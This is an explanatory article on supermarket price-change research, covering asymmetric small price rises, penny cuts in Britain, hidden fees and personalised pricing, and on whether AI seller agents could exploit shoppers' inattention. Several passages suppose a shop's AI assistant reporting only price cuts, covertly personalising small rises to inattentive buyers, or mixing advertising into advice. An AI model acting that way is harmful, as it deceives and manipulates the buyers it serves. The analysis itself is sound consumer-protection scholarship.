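# AI Sales Agents and Unnoticed Price Changes: What the Supermarket Evidence Shows

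## Posted prices, personalised prices and AI agents that sell

Supermarkets change many of their prices by only a few cents, and some economists argue that they do so because shoppers do not notice. Retailers have meanwhile begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to set prices, to guide shoppers through purchases and, in experiments, to negotiate with a buyer's agent over what to buy and at what price. Whether sellers can use these systems to profit from the same inattention is an open question.

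A hypothetical shopper buys the same ten items on two consecutive Saturdays. On the second Saturday, bread, milk, pasta, rice, yoghurt and beans each cost one cent less, and tinned tomatoes cost two cents less. Eggs cost the same, but coffee has gone up by 45 cents and cheese by 30. Seven of the nine price changes are cuts, but her bill has risen from $41.20 to $41.87. If she judges the store by how many of its prices fell, she will think it has become cheaper. She would need both receipts, or to remember what coffee cost the week before, to realise that it hasn't.

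The sums are made up, but the pattern is based on a real case. In *Pricing in inflationary times*, Chakraborty, Dobson and colleagues (2015) tracked weekly prices at Tesco, Asda and Sainsbury's, then Britain's three leading supermarket chains. During the food inflation of 2008, the basket became more expensive even though more prices fell than rose, and many of the cuts were of a single penny. They interpreted this as obfuscation, which means arranging prices so that buyers find it hard to see what they pay in total or to compare sellers. Price records alone cannot confirm that interpretation, because they don't show what managers intended or what shoppers noticed.

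An AI system might have picked the nine changes, or it might have been the assistant in the store's app that filled the basket and listed the seven savings first. In either role, it could make a different choice for every shopper and keep the choices that nobody remarked on. The British chains, which each had one national price list, did not do this. Could a seller exploit inattention in this way, and does any seller already do it?

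### Four ways to price a bag of coffee

A posted price is the same for everyone who shops at the same place and time. For example, the store might put $7.99 on the shelf label for the coffee and charge every customer that amount. The US consumer-protection agency treats this as what shoppers reasonably expect, both in stores and on retailers' websites (*Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing*, 2026). A posted price can still differ between towns or between weeks. The British chains were unusually strict, as each charged the same prices in its large stores across the country.

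A dynamic price changes with supply, demand or time but is the same for all buyers at any given moment. The store might charge $8.49 for the coffee on Saturday morning, when the aisles are full, and $7.79 on Tuesday night. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives air fares and hotel rooms as examples of dynamic pricing, which it distinguishes from personalised pricing.

A store sets a personalised price for one person, using data about that person. Its app might show the coffee at $8.79 to a shopper who buys that brand every month and never looks at another, and at $7.29 to her neighbour, who switches brands for a discount. When the FTC announced its draft policy, it defined the practice as using personal data to charge what a company believes the individual is willing to spend. Economists use "willingness to pay" for the highest price at which a given buyer would still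 buy. Sellers cannot observe this directly, so they have to estimate it from things such as a person's likely income, interests or location. Critics call the practice surveillance pricing, which emphasises the data. Personalisation may lower a price as well as raise it.

Some prices have always depended on the buyer. Insurers and lenders must assess each customer's risk, and the FTC sets these cases aside. It is concerned about goods such as groceries, which sellers have customarily offered at one price to everyone, and it concedes that nobody has a clear picture of how far businesses have moved away from that custom.

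The fourth kind is the randomised price test. The app shows a bag of coffee at $7.99 to a random half of its users and at $8.29 to the other half, and the store counts how many in each half still buy it. The aim is to learn how demand responds to price, as in the tests that ran on the grocery delivery platform Instacart. Such a test doesn't require personal data. But two friends comparing phones in the aisle could see two prices for the same coffee under either a randomised test or personalised pricing, and they couldn't tell which it was without knowing how the app assigned the prices. Unequal prices alone therefore don't show that anyone used personal data.

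None of these definitions specifies the size of a price change, and a rise of three cents is possible under all four. The supermarket evidence, though, comes essentially from posted prices. A suspicious shopper in that market could have compared her receipt with her neighbour's and expected the prices to match. That check is much less useful under personalised prices, because there is no common price.

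### Setting the price, presenting it, bargaining over it

An AI system can do three jobs in a sale, and the buyer sees something different in each.

The first is to set the price. Fares at the ride-hailing company Lyft are a familiar case. The FTC uses rideshare fares as its example of a price that varies with local supply and demand, even between neighbourhoods, and with features of the ride. Software that sets such a fare works for the platform and doesn't need to talk to the rider, who sees the fare and accepts or declines it.

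The second job is to present prices, fees and terms once a price exists. A checkout assistant does this by choosing which product comes up first, how to word a saving, and whether to show a delivery charge at once or on the last screen. (Advertising a low price and adding compulsory fees later in the purchase is called drip pricing.) Instacart's Cart Assistant is a current example of a checkout assistant. It already brings in bigger orders, and the company now wants to sell advertisements inside the conversations, according to the payments news site PYMNTS's *Instacart’s AI Assistant Turns Chitchat Into Cha-Ching* (2026). The assistant may well help a shopper with her list, but Instacart pays for it and needs it to raise Instacart's revenue.

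The commercial reasons for this extend beyond groceries. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) points out that language models, the systems behind chat assistants, cost a great deal to train and run, and that usage has grown faster than revenue. Advertising is an obvious way to close the gap. Retailers also want shoppers who now take their questions to chatbots to ask them on the stores' own websites, according to PYMNTS's *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026). Salvi and colleagues also note that users can scroll past sponsored results on a search page, but in a chat the same model answers the question, selects the products and writes the descriptions, so users can't see which parts are advice and which are advertising.

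The agents discussed so far are seller agents, AI systems that act for the seller in a transaction. Buyer agents act for the buyer, and shops differ in whether they allow them. In October 2026 Walmart introduced tools that let outside agents, such as Meta's Muse, shop for its customers, while Amazon bars them, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Walmart welcomes AI shopping agents* (2026). The e-commerce platform Shopify lets a compatible agent prepare a purchase, which the buyer then approves, according to EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (2026).

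An agent's tasks alone do not show whether it works for the shopper or the shop. MobileSyrup's *Amazon brings agentic shopping to Canada* (2026) reports that Amazon's own shopping agent compares products, fills the cart and tracks prices. The shopper with the more expensive coffee failed to track prices, but the agent that does so here is supplied by the shop.

Bargaining, the third job, differs from the other two because the price is not settled when the conversation starts. Either side may offer a concession, a cut in price or an improvement in terms, which the other side is meant to notice. A seller who takes a dollar off the coffee during a negotiation without saying so has wasted the dollar. A small price rise on the shelf, if it works at all, works because shoppers do not notice it, so evidence about such rises does not automatically apply to concessions, or the reverse.

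The best illustration of this job is an experiment in *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026). A language model shopped for wireless headphones on a consumer's behalf, in a conversation of up to four turns with a second model acting for the seller. The conversation was closer to a sales talk than to haggling, but the two sides' interests conflicted as they would in a negotiation. The seller would most like to know the consumer's willingness to pay, since that is the most it can charge without losing the sale, while the buyer would like to keep the figure private. But a buyer agent needs to know something about the person to shop sensibly, for example that they are a graduate student who needs headphones for the bus and the library, and the questions it asks may reveal the figure. To test for this, Alavi and Nozari had a third model read each conversation and estimate the consumer's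 willingness to pay.

### Ripples and inattention

Ling, Ray and Levy (2025), in *Retail Price Ripples*, compare small changes in retail prices to ripples in a stream, which get lost among the larger waves. A price ripple is a change of a few cents, small enough that many shoppers may not notice it. The definition depends only on the size of the change, so a three-cent rise that every customer spots is still a ripple.

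Inattention means not using available information. A shopper may put a bag of coffee in her basket without comparing the price on the label with last week's. This need not be careless. If she buys one bag a week, a three-cent increase costs her $1.56 a year, and to catch it and others like it she would have to remember dozens of prices from week to week. Economists call it rational inattention when someone ignores information because the effort of attending to it outweighs the benefit. In *Asymmetric Price Adjustment Over the Business Cycle*, Levy, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that shoppers who are short of time might ignore small price changes.

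Inattention is also easy to confuse with indifference. Another shopper may notice the three cents but buy the coffee anyway because she doesn't mind. She hasn't been tricked, but the till records the same sale as it would if she had missed the change.

Researchers have reported two opposite patterns among these small changes. In the first, small price rises outnumber small price cuts, while large changes show no such imbalance. Chen, Levy and colleagues reported this pattern in 2008 in *Asymmetric price adjustment in the small*, and the literature calls it asymmetric pricing in the small, or APIS. The inattention account is that a store gains three cents per sale from a three-cent rise that shoppers ignore, but loses three cents per sale from a cut they ignore and wins no extra customers. In the second pattern, called the reverse asymmetry or APIS-R, small cuts outnumber small rises, as in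 the invented shopping trip.

The popular claim that retailers hide price rises among many small cuts is based on APIS-R. Ling and colleagues mention this tactic as one of two ways retailers could raise their profits, the other being to make many small rises. Ling (2021), in *An Investigation of Asymmetric Pricing “In the Small”*, found APIS-R at 40 of 161 US retailers and APIS at 93.

The two accounts make different assumptions about what shoppers notice. In the APIS account, small price rises are profitable only if the shopper misses them. In the popular account, where small cuts hide large rises, she must somehow register the small cuts, or at least come away with the impression that prices are falling, while losing track of the few large rises and of the total. Ling notes that this conflicts with theories of inattention, which generally predict that retailers will not make small cuts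 at all. An experiment showing that people overlook three-cent changes would therefore support the APIS account and, if anything, count against the popular one.

### The three links

The supermarket evidence counts against AI agents only if sellers make such price changes, buyers fail to notice them, and AI agents can and do take advantage of that failure.

Price records provide evidence on the first link but hardly any on the second, because they don't show whether a shopper missed the rise or noticed it and bought anyway. Finding that out requires testing or questioning buyers. The third link contains two claims. Researchers can test what an agent is able to do by giving it a price to set or a product to promote and watching what happens. It is harder to establish what sellers' agents actually do in the market because, as Salvi and colleagues observe, an auditor needs access to a system's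 objectives, constraints and logs.

The links are not independent either. Rational inattention depends on attention taking effort, and a buyer agent that reads every label could remove nearly all of that effort. The second link might then fail for anyone who uses such an agent, even if sellers keep changing prices by a few cents. This depends on the agent working for the buyer, because a shop's own assistant could track the same prices and report only the seven cuts.

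## Why small unnoticed price changes can raise profit

A retailer can exploit inattention only if a price change of a few cents is worth making, and Chen and colleagues explain how it could be. Rethinking every purchase takes effort, so a shopper decides once how much of a product to buy at the current price, then keeps buying that amount until the price has changed enough to make reconsidering worthwhile. Her range of inattention is the range of price changes too small for her to react to.

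Chen and colleagues modeled this formally in a 2004 version of the paper. A shopper splits her budget between two products, and the price of one changes by a factor θ, so that θ = 1.1 means a 10% rise. If she ignores the change, she buys the same amount of that product as before and spends what is left on the other. When she values the two products equally, the satisfaction (utility) she loses by not rethinking is −ln(θ(2 − θ)). She ignores the change whenever this loss is smaller than x, the effort of thinking about it, measured in utility. With x = 0.01, she ignores price changes of up to about 10% in either direction.

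She loses little money by not noticing the price rise. Suppose she spends $100 a week, $50 on each product. If one price rises 10% and she buys the same amount, she pays $5 more. Noticing the rise would let her move some of her spending to the other product, which is worth about 50 cents to her, but it would not get the $5 back. For a 1% rise, noticing would be worth half a cent.

Chen and colleagues contrast such a shopper, who could notice the change if she tried, with someone who can't feel the difference between 74°F and 75°F. In 2004 they expected the imbalance between small rises and small cuts to be weaker online, where search engines make prices easy to compare. But the range of unnoticed changes shrinks more slowly than the effort that attention takes. If attention took a hundredth of the effort, the range in this model would fall from 10% to 1%, which is still four cents on a $4.00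 product.

Suppose a store sells 1,000 units a week at $4.00, and each unit costs the store $3.00. If buyers noticed every price change, weekly sales would fall by ten units for each cent added to the price and rise by ten for each cent cut. The last column shows what happens if buyers ignore changes of up to 10 cents.

| New price | Weekly profit if all buyers react | Weekly profit if buyers ignore changes up to 10 cents |
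|---|---|---|
| $3.80 | $960.00 | $960.00 |
| $3.95 | $997.50 | $950.00 |
| $4.00 | $1,000.00 | $1,000.00 |
| $4.05 | $997.50 | $1,050.00 |
| $4.10 | $990.00 | $1,100.00 |
| $4.20 | $960.00 | $960.00 |

With attentive buyers, the store makes the most profit at $4.00 and loses $2.50 by moving five cents either way. With inattentive buyers, a five-cent rise adds $50 a week and a five-cent cut loses $50, because the same 1,000 people buy in each case. A 20-cent change costs the store $40 in either direction. The store therefore has a reason to prefer small rises to small cuts, but no reason to prefer large rises to large cuts, a pattern called APIS.

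The example is oversimplified because a cut from $4.00 to $3.95 changes the first digit. *Left-Digit Bias* (2026) models shoppers who consider a product only if its price is below some whole number, which differs from person to person. Someone whose limit is $4 would consider the product at $3.95 but not at $4.00, so the cut might win customers. Chakraborty and colleagues similarly suggest that few shoppers may notice a rise from 85p to 89p, but more are likely to notice the smaller rise from 88p to 91p. The size of a change is therefore only a rough guide to whether it falls within the range.

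The arithmetic shows why a small price rise is more profitable than a small cut, but not why a store would make small rises repeatedly, since its best move is a single jump to $4.10. Chen and colleagues accept this, and attribute further changes to shifting costs and market conditions. They don't rule out small cuts, and their 2006 working paper lists several reasons for them, such as matching a rival's price, clearing food near its expiry date or applying a manager's rule to take 2% off a whole category. They also mention an explanation of APIS that doesn't involve inattention. If small cost increases were more common than small cost decreases, prices could show the same imbalance even if every shopper read every label.

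A small price increase can raise profit even when the buyer notices it, as long as the buyer has some reason not to react. *Asymmetric Wholesale Pricing* (Ray, Chen and colleagues, 2006) applies the same reasoning to manufacturers selling to retailers. If changing shelf prices costs a retailer money, it will leave them alone when a wholesale price moves slightly, so the manufacturer can charge a little more without losing sales.

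### When small rises add up

If a five-cent rise earns a store $50 a week, the store will be tempted to raise the price again. Whether a second rise works depends on which price buyers compare the new one with.

Suppose the store raises its $4.00 price by five cents every week. A buyer who compares each price only with last week's never reacts, so she is paying $4.50 after ten weeks, and her rule sets no limit on how high the price can go. A buyer who remembers the $4.00 at which she last thought about the purchase will accept $4.05 and $4.10, but $4.15 is outside her range. If all buyers are like her, sales drop to 850 units at $4.15 and weekly profit falls from $1,100 to $977.50, which is less than the store earned before the increases.

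Chen and colleagues assume that buyers compare the current price with an older one they remember. They conclude that a store cannot keep making small rises, and can raise the price only to the top of the range that buyers don't notice. Once buyers have reacted, they remember the new price instead, and the range moves with it.

*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) offers a third possibility, that consumers notice prices at random. In each period the consumer either notices the current prices or keeps using the ones she remembers. If she has a four-in-five chance of missing the price each week, the price she remembers is on average four weeks old. With weekly five-cent rises, she therefore thinks the product is on average 20 cents cheaper than it is. She catches up occasionally, but no particular rise is certain to alert her. However, this model gives the store no reason to keep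 its rises small, because she is as likely to miss a 50-cent rise as a five-cent one.

Buyers may also expect the rises. In the 2004 model, shoppers know from the start that the store will raise the price to the top of their range, so the store sets a lower opening price. If an attentive buyer would pay $4.00 in each period and the range is 10%, an inattentive buyer pays about $3.81 in the first period and $4.19 in the second. Both pay $8.00 in total, and the inattentive buyer saves some effort. Chen and colleagues even argue that customers benefit from ignoring small rises. The extra $50 a week in the table therefore comes from buyers who didn't expect the rise or had no chance to benefit from a lower price beforehand.

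### Many small cuts around a large rise

Chakraborty and colleagues see a different use for small changes. People buy a basket of groceries, but they hear about the prices of individual products. If shoppers judge the basket by whether most prices have risen or fallen, a store can influence that judgement cheaply. For example, it could cut the prices of 20 products by 1p each and raise the price of another by 40p. Although 20 of the 21 changes are cuts, a basket containing one of each product would cost 20p more.

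The store can count its penny price cuts and advertise the total, so a shopper need not notice any of them on the shelf. This partly explains how penny cuts could impress shoppers who overlook them, but it makes the argument depend on advertising, which the inattention account does not require.

The tactic also has to pay for itself. If each of the 20 products sells 1,000 units a week, the cuts cost the store £200 a week. Suppose the remaining product is the one from the table, with pounds in place of dollars. A 40p rise increases the profit on each unit from £1.00 to £1.40, so the store gains if it still sells more than about 860 of its usual 1,000. Fully attentive buyers would take only 600. The small cuts must therefore make buyers react much less to the large rise, and the inattention account gives no reason to expect that, because 40p is far outside the range it covers. The cuts cost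 less on products that few people buy, which is where Chakraborty and colleagues tended to find them.

They also make a more general argument about noise, from economic theory. A shopper has only a rough idea of what her basket would cost at each chain. When many prices move at once, in both directions, her estimate becomes less reliable and she is less likely to switch to the cheaper store. Each chain then loses fewer customers when it raises its prices. This argument requires only that she be confused about which store is cheaper, not that she count price cuts or believe advertisements.

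The two accounts predict opposite patterns. Stores that exploit a range of inattention should produce APIS, while stores that hide rises in the basket should produce APIS-R, along with more rises than cuts among the larger changes. Stores can exploit inattention in any year, but hiding rises makes sense mainly when the basket is getting more expensive. Chakraborty and colleagues add that hiding rises is risky, since rivals may take the cuts seriously and start a real price war, or customers may find out. British newspapers exposed the penny cuts in 2009.

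Chakraborty and colleagues try to reconcile the two patterns by imagining two stores that both need to raise the cost of a basket. Each store can make large cuts on a few products, make many small cuts, or raise prices by less and cut nothing. They argue that the last option is probably the worst, and that the stores could settle on either of the others. A few large cuts or many small ones would distract shoppers from the price rises.

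This is plausible, but it weakens obfuscation as an explanation. If the same motive can produce either pattern, counting small rises and small cuts cannot show whether the motive was there. Chakraborty and colleagues concede that obfuscation is more a concept or a range of activities than a predictive theory. The inattention account is easier to refute because many small price cuts in a market would count against it.

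### Fees that come after the headline price

In both accounts, anyone who looks can see each product's price on the shelf. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) studies prices that buyers don't see, or don't think about, when they choose a seller, such as the price of printer ink or bank charges. A seller "shrouds" such a price by hiding it even though revealing it would cost almost nothing.

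Competition may not put a stop to this, even though an honest rival could expose the hidden charge and take the customers. Gabaix and Laibson explain why with an invented example about hotels. A room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests who don't think ahead spend another $20 on parking, telephone calls and room service, which we assume cost the hotel nothing. Competition therefore pushes the advertised price of the room down to $80. A rival called Transparent charges $100 with all extras free, and warns travellers about Hilton's extra charges.

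The warning informs guests, but it doesn't win Transparent their business. A guest who knows about Hilton's extras can avoid them, for instance by taking a taxi instead of renting a car that needs parking. If she values the inconvenience at $10, a stay at Hilton costs her $90 in all, so she has no reason to pay Transparent $100. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing: a seller that educates a rival's customers makes them less profitable to the rival but doesn't attract them to itself.

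The result depends on how many guests fail to think ahead. If 60% do, Hilton earns an average of $12 per guest from extras and charges $88 for the room. An informed guest pays $88 plus $10 worth of trouble to avoid the extras, which is less than the $100 she would pay at Transparent, so she stays at Hilton. If only 40% fail to think ahead, the room costs $92, her total is $102, and she chooses Transparent. In general, hidden prices persist when the share of buyers who fail to think ahead is greater than the cost of avoiding the extra divided by the highest price the seller can charge for it. In this example, the threshold is $10 divided by $20, or one half.

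In this model, competition makes hotels return the money from hidden extras through lower room prices, so hotels as a group earn no more. Unsuspecting guests subsidise informed ones. An individual hotel still can't drop its hidden extras without charging more for the room than its rivals do. Chen and colleagues' forward-looking shoppers get their money back in much the same way as the hotel guests, through a low opening price.

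Drip pricing is a slightly different case, because the buyer can't avoid a compulsory fee by planning ahead. Gabaix and Laibson conclude in a footnote that sellers hide the fee and charge the maximum as long as some buyers remain unsuspecting, and that the headline price falls to match. How much of the fee buyers get back through a lower headline price therefore depends on how hard sellers compete on that price.

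The model fits fees and contract terms much better than small price changes. A shopper who picks up a product at $4.05 can see the full price. She may not have noticed that it used to be $4.00, but she can find that out without a rival exposing a hidden charge. She could also avoid the increase by buying another brand on the spot, whereas a hotel guest learns the price of parking after arriving with a car.

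### A different rise for each buyer

So far we have assumed that all buyers have the same range of price changes they don't notice. Chen and colleagues expect this range to vary with how much a person's time is worth, how practised they are at comparing prices, and the season, since shoppers may be less attentive around holidays. A store with one shelf price has to compromise between buyers with different ranges, but a seller that knew each buyer's range would not have to.

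Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 buyers at $4.00 ignore rises of up to three cents and the other 200 ignore rises of up to 15 cents. Those who notice a rise react as the attentive buyers did in the table. If everyone must pay the same price, the store does best with a three-cent rise, which adds $30 a week. A 15-cent rise would add only $12, because it drives away too many of the 800, so their attention protects the other 200 from the larger rise. If the store can charge the two groups different prices, it adds three cents for the 800 and 15 for the 200, and earns an extra $54 a week. The $24 it gains over the single price comes entirely from the 200 less attentive buyers.

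The effect of personalised prices, however, depends on the mix of buyers. With 500 attentive and 500 inattentive buyers, the best single price is 15 cents higher, which adds $63.75 a week to profit, and the attentive buyers pay it or go without. Separate prices would increase the gain to $90 a week, but the attentive buyers would face a rise of only three cents. Personalisation makes inattentive buyers worse off only where there were enough attentive buyers to keep the single price down.

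To find these ranges, the seller needs repeat purchases and some feedback from them. An app might raise one customer's price by two cents a week. If she remembers the original $4.00 and her range is 15 cents, the price passes her limit in the eighth week. But by then the test has alerted her, and the price she remembers has changed. The seller also learns very little from a sale about whether the customer noticed the rise, because with the demand assumed here, 84 of every 100 buyers who noticed a 16-cent rise would still buy. A customer who doesn't buy may just have coffee left at home.

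Software that raises a price for as long as a customer keeps buying will collect money both from people who missed the rise and from people who saw it and didn't mind. It would be exploiting both inattention and willingness to pay, and its inability to distinguish them may not matter for profit.

Changing prices must also be cheap. The seller in the example gains 15 cents a week from each inattentive buyer, which wouldn't cover much work replacing paper labels. The two accounts, by overlapping teams, are hard to reconcile on this point. Ray and colleagues assume that retailers don't respond to small wholesale changes because new shelf prices are costly, while Chen and colleagues report frequent changes of a cent or two at the same Chicago supermarket chain. An app largely removes this cost because it can show a new price without anyone replacing a label.

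Finally, the practice depends on buyers not comparing prices with each other. An inattentive customer who pays $4.15 may have forgotten last month's price, but she can still see $4.03 on a friend's phone and could ask the friend to place the order. If the practice became widely known, she might also start to read prices more carefully, since a wide range of inattention would now cost her more than it costs other people.

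### Why a concession is not a ripple

A concession works only if the buyer notices it, so the range of inattention, within which buyers overlook price changes, can't explain why a concession succeeds. Chen and colleagues point out that shops have the same problem with price cuts and put up sale signs to solve it.

A ripple also depends on the buyer remembering an earlier price. Someone negotiating over a product she has never bought may have no such price, except perhaps the seller's opening offer. It would be strange to rely on a range of unnoticed changes around that offer, because the seller chose it and the buyer expects it to change.

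Buyers can still overlook the parts of a deal that nobody is bargaining over. Suppose a seller takes $40 off a $1,000 laptop, adds $25 for delivery and shortens the return period from 30 days to 14. A buyer who notices only the discount believes she is $40 better off, when she is really $15 better off and has less time to return the laptop. The delivery charge works like one of Gabaix and Laibson's hidden fees. If she can collect the laptop herself, the charge is an avoidable extra, like hotel parking.

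Negotiations often involve large sums, and Chen and colleagues expect people to be more attentive when they spend more. But they suggest that a car buyer may still read $14,889 as fourteen thousand eight hundred. A dealer could therefore add an $89 fee to a $14,800 price without the buyer noticing, but would waste money by offering an $89 discount that the buyer overlooked.

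## What supermarket price records show

Supermarket records show both predicted patterns, an excess of small price rises and an excess of small price cuts, sometimes for the same kind of product. Neither pattern proves a motive, because inflation, competition, the cost of changing a price and the way a data company averages prices can also produce more small changes in one direction than the other.

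### A Chicago chain with more small rises

Dominick's was a supermarket chain with 94 stores and about a quarter of the market in the Chicago area. Chen and colleagues studied its records for the 400 weeks from September 1989 to May 1997. The records contain the weekly prices customers paid at the till for 18,037 products, 98.7 million prices in all.

One of those products was a 12-ounce can of frozen orange juice. Over the eight years, one store raised the price by five cents or less 24 times and lowered it by five cents or less 11 times.

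The chain raised prices 10.3 million times and cut them 9.4 million times. About 17% of the rises (roughly 1.76 million) and 14% of the cuts (roughly 1.32 million) were of five cents or less. These small changes were less than a sixth of the total but accounted for about half of the surplus of rises over cuts. The imbalance fades somewhere between 10 and 15 cents, or about 5% of the average price. Among larger changes, rises are more common at some sizes and cuts at others. Temporary discounts probably don't explain the imbalance, since a product that goes on sale and comes off again adds one cut and one rise.

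### How the threshold test works

To find where the imbalance ends, researchers count the rises and cuts of exactly one cent, then those of exactly two cents, and so on. At each size they ask whether the counts differ by more than chance would produce if rises and cuts were equally likely. With R rises and F cuts, the test statistic is z = (R − F)/√(R + F). Chance alone would push z beyond 1.96 in one direction or the other about one time in twenty, so researchers treat anything beyond that as a real imbalance. Some invented counts show how it behaves:

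| Rises | Cuts | Rises as a share of changes | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 60% | 0.63 |
| 60 | 40 | 60% | 2.00 |
| 5,100 | 4,900 | 51% | 2.00 |
| 501,000 | 499,000 | 50.1% | 2.00 |

Ling's thesis defines the asymmetry threshold as the size of price change at which the imbalance between rises and cuts first disappears or changes direction. Chen and colleagues define it as the last size at which rises significantly outnumber cuts. If rises lead at one to four cents, tie with cuts at five and lead again from six to nine, the threshold is five cents under Ling's definition and nine under Chen and colleagues'. It would therefore be unwise to compare thresholds from the two studies directly.

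At Dominick's the threshold averaged 11.3 cents over 27 product categories, and ranged from zero for shampoo to 30 cents for painkillers. (Beer and cigarettes are missing because the law regulates them heavily.)

The table also shows a weakness of the method. With a million price changes, a lead of 50.1% to 49.9% passes the test, so a high threshold may mean only that the researchers had a lot of data. The formula also treats every price change as a separate decision. Dominick's set prices for the whole chain, with some variation between stores, so one decision to add two cents to orange juice could count more than 90 times. The direction of an imbalance is therefore more informative than the exact threshold.

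### More small cuts in Britain

Chakraborty and colleagues followed 370 products, mostly packaged groceries, that Tesco, Asda and Sainsbury's all sold between late 2003 and 2010. Price collectors recorded the shelf prices by hand each week. Cuts made up more than half of all price changes throughout the period, and their share peaked when food inflation did. Cuts outnumbered rises among changes of up to about five pence, but rises were more common from about ten pence upwards.

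Repeating the Chicago test in 13 product categories showed more small price cuts than small increases in every category, with an average threshold of 4.5p. Asda and Tesco made far more penny cuts than Sainsbury's. In the early years, Sainsbury's raised prices somewhat more often than it cut them, making it more like Dominick's.

Chakraborty and colleagues ran several tests of whether the chains made these cuts to disguise the rises, and most of the tests rely on timing. Asda's prices were rising faster than general inflation in 134 of 314 weeks, and Asda made more penny cuts than usual in 105. If the two were unrelated, they would have coincided in about 45 weeks, but they did so in about 68. Tesco and Sainsbury's show a similar excess. The calculation assumes that each week is independent of the one before, but the penny cuts were concentrated in 2008 and 2009, so a single long episode may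 account for most of the overlap.

The test that the researchers consider possibly their strongest uses first digits. Shoppers are more likely to notice a rise that changes the first digit of a price, so a chain that uses price cuts as a distraction should make more cuts in weeks when it makes many such rises. The numbers of cuts and first-digit rises did go up and down together, with correlations of 0.45 at Asda, 0.49 at Tesco and 0.23 at Sainsbury's. But a check reported in a footnote failed, because Asda did not tend to make more cuts than Tesco when it made more first-digit rises than Tesco. A chain hiding its own rises ought to produce both patterns, whereas a food crisis that forced every chain to reprice its shelves would produce only the correlations within each chain.

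Chakraborty and colleagues also drew 100 random shopping baskets for each week and found that the cost of a basket varied more in weeks with more penny cuts. They infer that the cuts made the chains harder to compare. But a few pennies can hardly have widened the spread of baskets costing about £60, so larger price moves in the same weeks probably explain the correlation. The same exercise provides better evidence that the chains were hard to compare, whatever they intended. A 30-item basket was cheaper at Asda than at Sainsbury's in all but two weeks, but someone who had seen ten such baskets in a week could have established this statistically in only 10 of the 365 weeks.

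The advertising evidence is firmer. An archive of television commercials contains three Asda commercials from 2006–07 that boasted of hundreds of price cuts, and 36 from 2008–09. The number for Tesco rose from one to 21. So the chains counted their cuts and advertised the total, as the obfuscation argument requires.

Competition remains a serious alternative explanation for the penny cuts. Chakraborty and colleagues reason that a chain has no competitive motive to take a penny off a price already below both rivals'. Such cuts made up 12.7% of Asda's lasting penny cuts, 3.9% of Tesco's and 0.8% of Sainsbury's. About 70% of Asda's lasting penny cuts started from a price equal to its cheapest rival's, and those could be either undercutting or obfuscation. The cuts also fell increasingly on branded goods. Among 30 pairs of matching branded and own-label products, the brands received 57% of Asda's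 cuts in 2007 and 82% in 2008. A chain might favour brands to impress shoppers or to win them from a rival that sells the same brands.

Undercutting can even produce the whole British pattern. *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles* (2021) describes price cycles in which rivals undercut each other in small steps until the price war becomes too costly. One firm then raises its price sharply and the others follow, which leaves a record of many small cuts and few large rises. In such a cycle, the same product's price would fall by pennies and then jump, whereas a chain that hides its rises can cut the prices of some products and raise those of others. Chakraborty and colleagues object that real competition would have reduced the chains' profit margins, which held steady. But penny cuts would barely reduce margins, particularly alongside larger rises.

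There is good British evidence of what the chains did and how they advertised it, but only circumstantial evidence of why they did it.

### Both patterns in the national American records

A single chain and three rivals in one country can't show how common either pattern is. Ling and colleagues went to a far larger source, the retail records of the market-research firm Nielsen, and analysed almost 79 billion weekly prices from 2006 to 2015. The prices come from about 35,000 US stores belonging to 161 retailers. Ling's 2021 thesis, which uses the same records, gives the breakdown:

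| | More small rises | More small cuts | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product types (527) | 247 | 164 | 116 |
| Retailers (161) | 93 | 40 | 28 |

Small price rises outnumbered small cuts in fewer than half of the product types, though this was still more common than the reverse. The average threshold was 18.1 cents where rises were more frequent and 7.4 cents where cuts were. Rises were more frequent for most kinds of food, including cereal, cheese and fresh produce, while cuts were more frequent for sweets, pet supplies, hair care, vitamins and kitchen gadgets. The inattention account doesn't obviously predict this division.

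Overall, small price rises only slightly outnumber small cuts. Ling counts 4.19 billion rises and 4.10 billion cuts of 17 cents or less, so rises were 50.5% of these changes, compared with about 57% of changes of up to five cents at Dominick's. With billions of observations, even a difference as small as Ling's is certain to be statistically significant (z is about 995). But a shopper who came across a small price change at random in the stores Ling covers had an almost even chance of seeing a cut.

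The thesis also compares its results with the Chicago ones for 23 categories that match at least roughly. In Chicago, small rises outnumbered small cuts in 22 of them. In the national records, small rises were more common in 11 and small cuts in ten. For toothpaste, rises outnumbered cuts in Chicago for changes of up to 18 cents, while cuts outnumbered rises in the national records for changes of up to five cents. The national records support the general finding that small changes are often lopsided, but not the direction found in Chicago for a given product. Lower inflation in the later period must explain some of the difference.

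### Inflation and the swings from year to year

To allow for rising costs, Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis using only months in which producer prices, the prices manufacturers charge, were flat or falling. The average threshold fell from 11.3 cents to 6.2 cents, and they concluded that inflation accounts for about half of the asymmetry.

That may overstate inflation's role, because the test finds less asymmetry in a smaller sample. The national records suggest this too. Among product types where small price rises outnumbered small cuts, Ling reports an average threshold of 18.1 cents over the whole decade, 11.8 cents in months when producer prices fell or did not change, and 12.6 cents in months when they rose by more than 0.5%. Smaller samples can explain why the threshold is lower in both groups of months than over the whole decade, whereas inflation cannot.

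Chen and colleagues have better evidence than this split. They built a price index for each category from Dominick's own prices and looked only at periods when the category was getting cheaper. Small rises still outnumbered small cuts for 125 of the 135 thresholds this produced. The same was true in 23 of the 27 categories when they kept only products whose prices had not risen over the eight years. The imbalance also grew as inflation fell. Annual inflation dropped from about 5% at the start of the records to 2.5% at the end, while the average threshold rose from 0.6 cents in the first 12 months to 9.0 cents in the last 12.

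In the national records, the relation runs the other way. These are Ling's yearly figures:

| Year | Asymmetry threshold | Which small changes led | Consumer price inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 21¢ | Rises | 3.23% |
| 2007 | 21¢ | Rises | 2.85% |
| 2008 | 37¢ | Rises | 3.84% |
| 2009 | 4¢ | Cuts | −0.36% |
| 2010 | 1¢ | Cuts | 1.64% |
| 2011 | 30¢ | Rises | 3.16% |
| 2012 | 1¢ | Cuts | 2.07% |
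| 2013 | 9¢ | Cuts | 1.46% |
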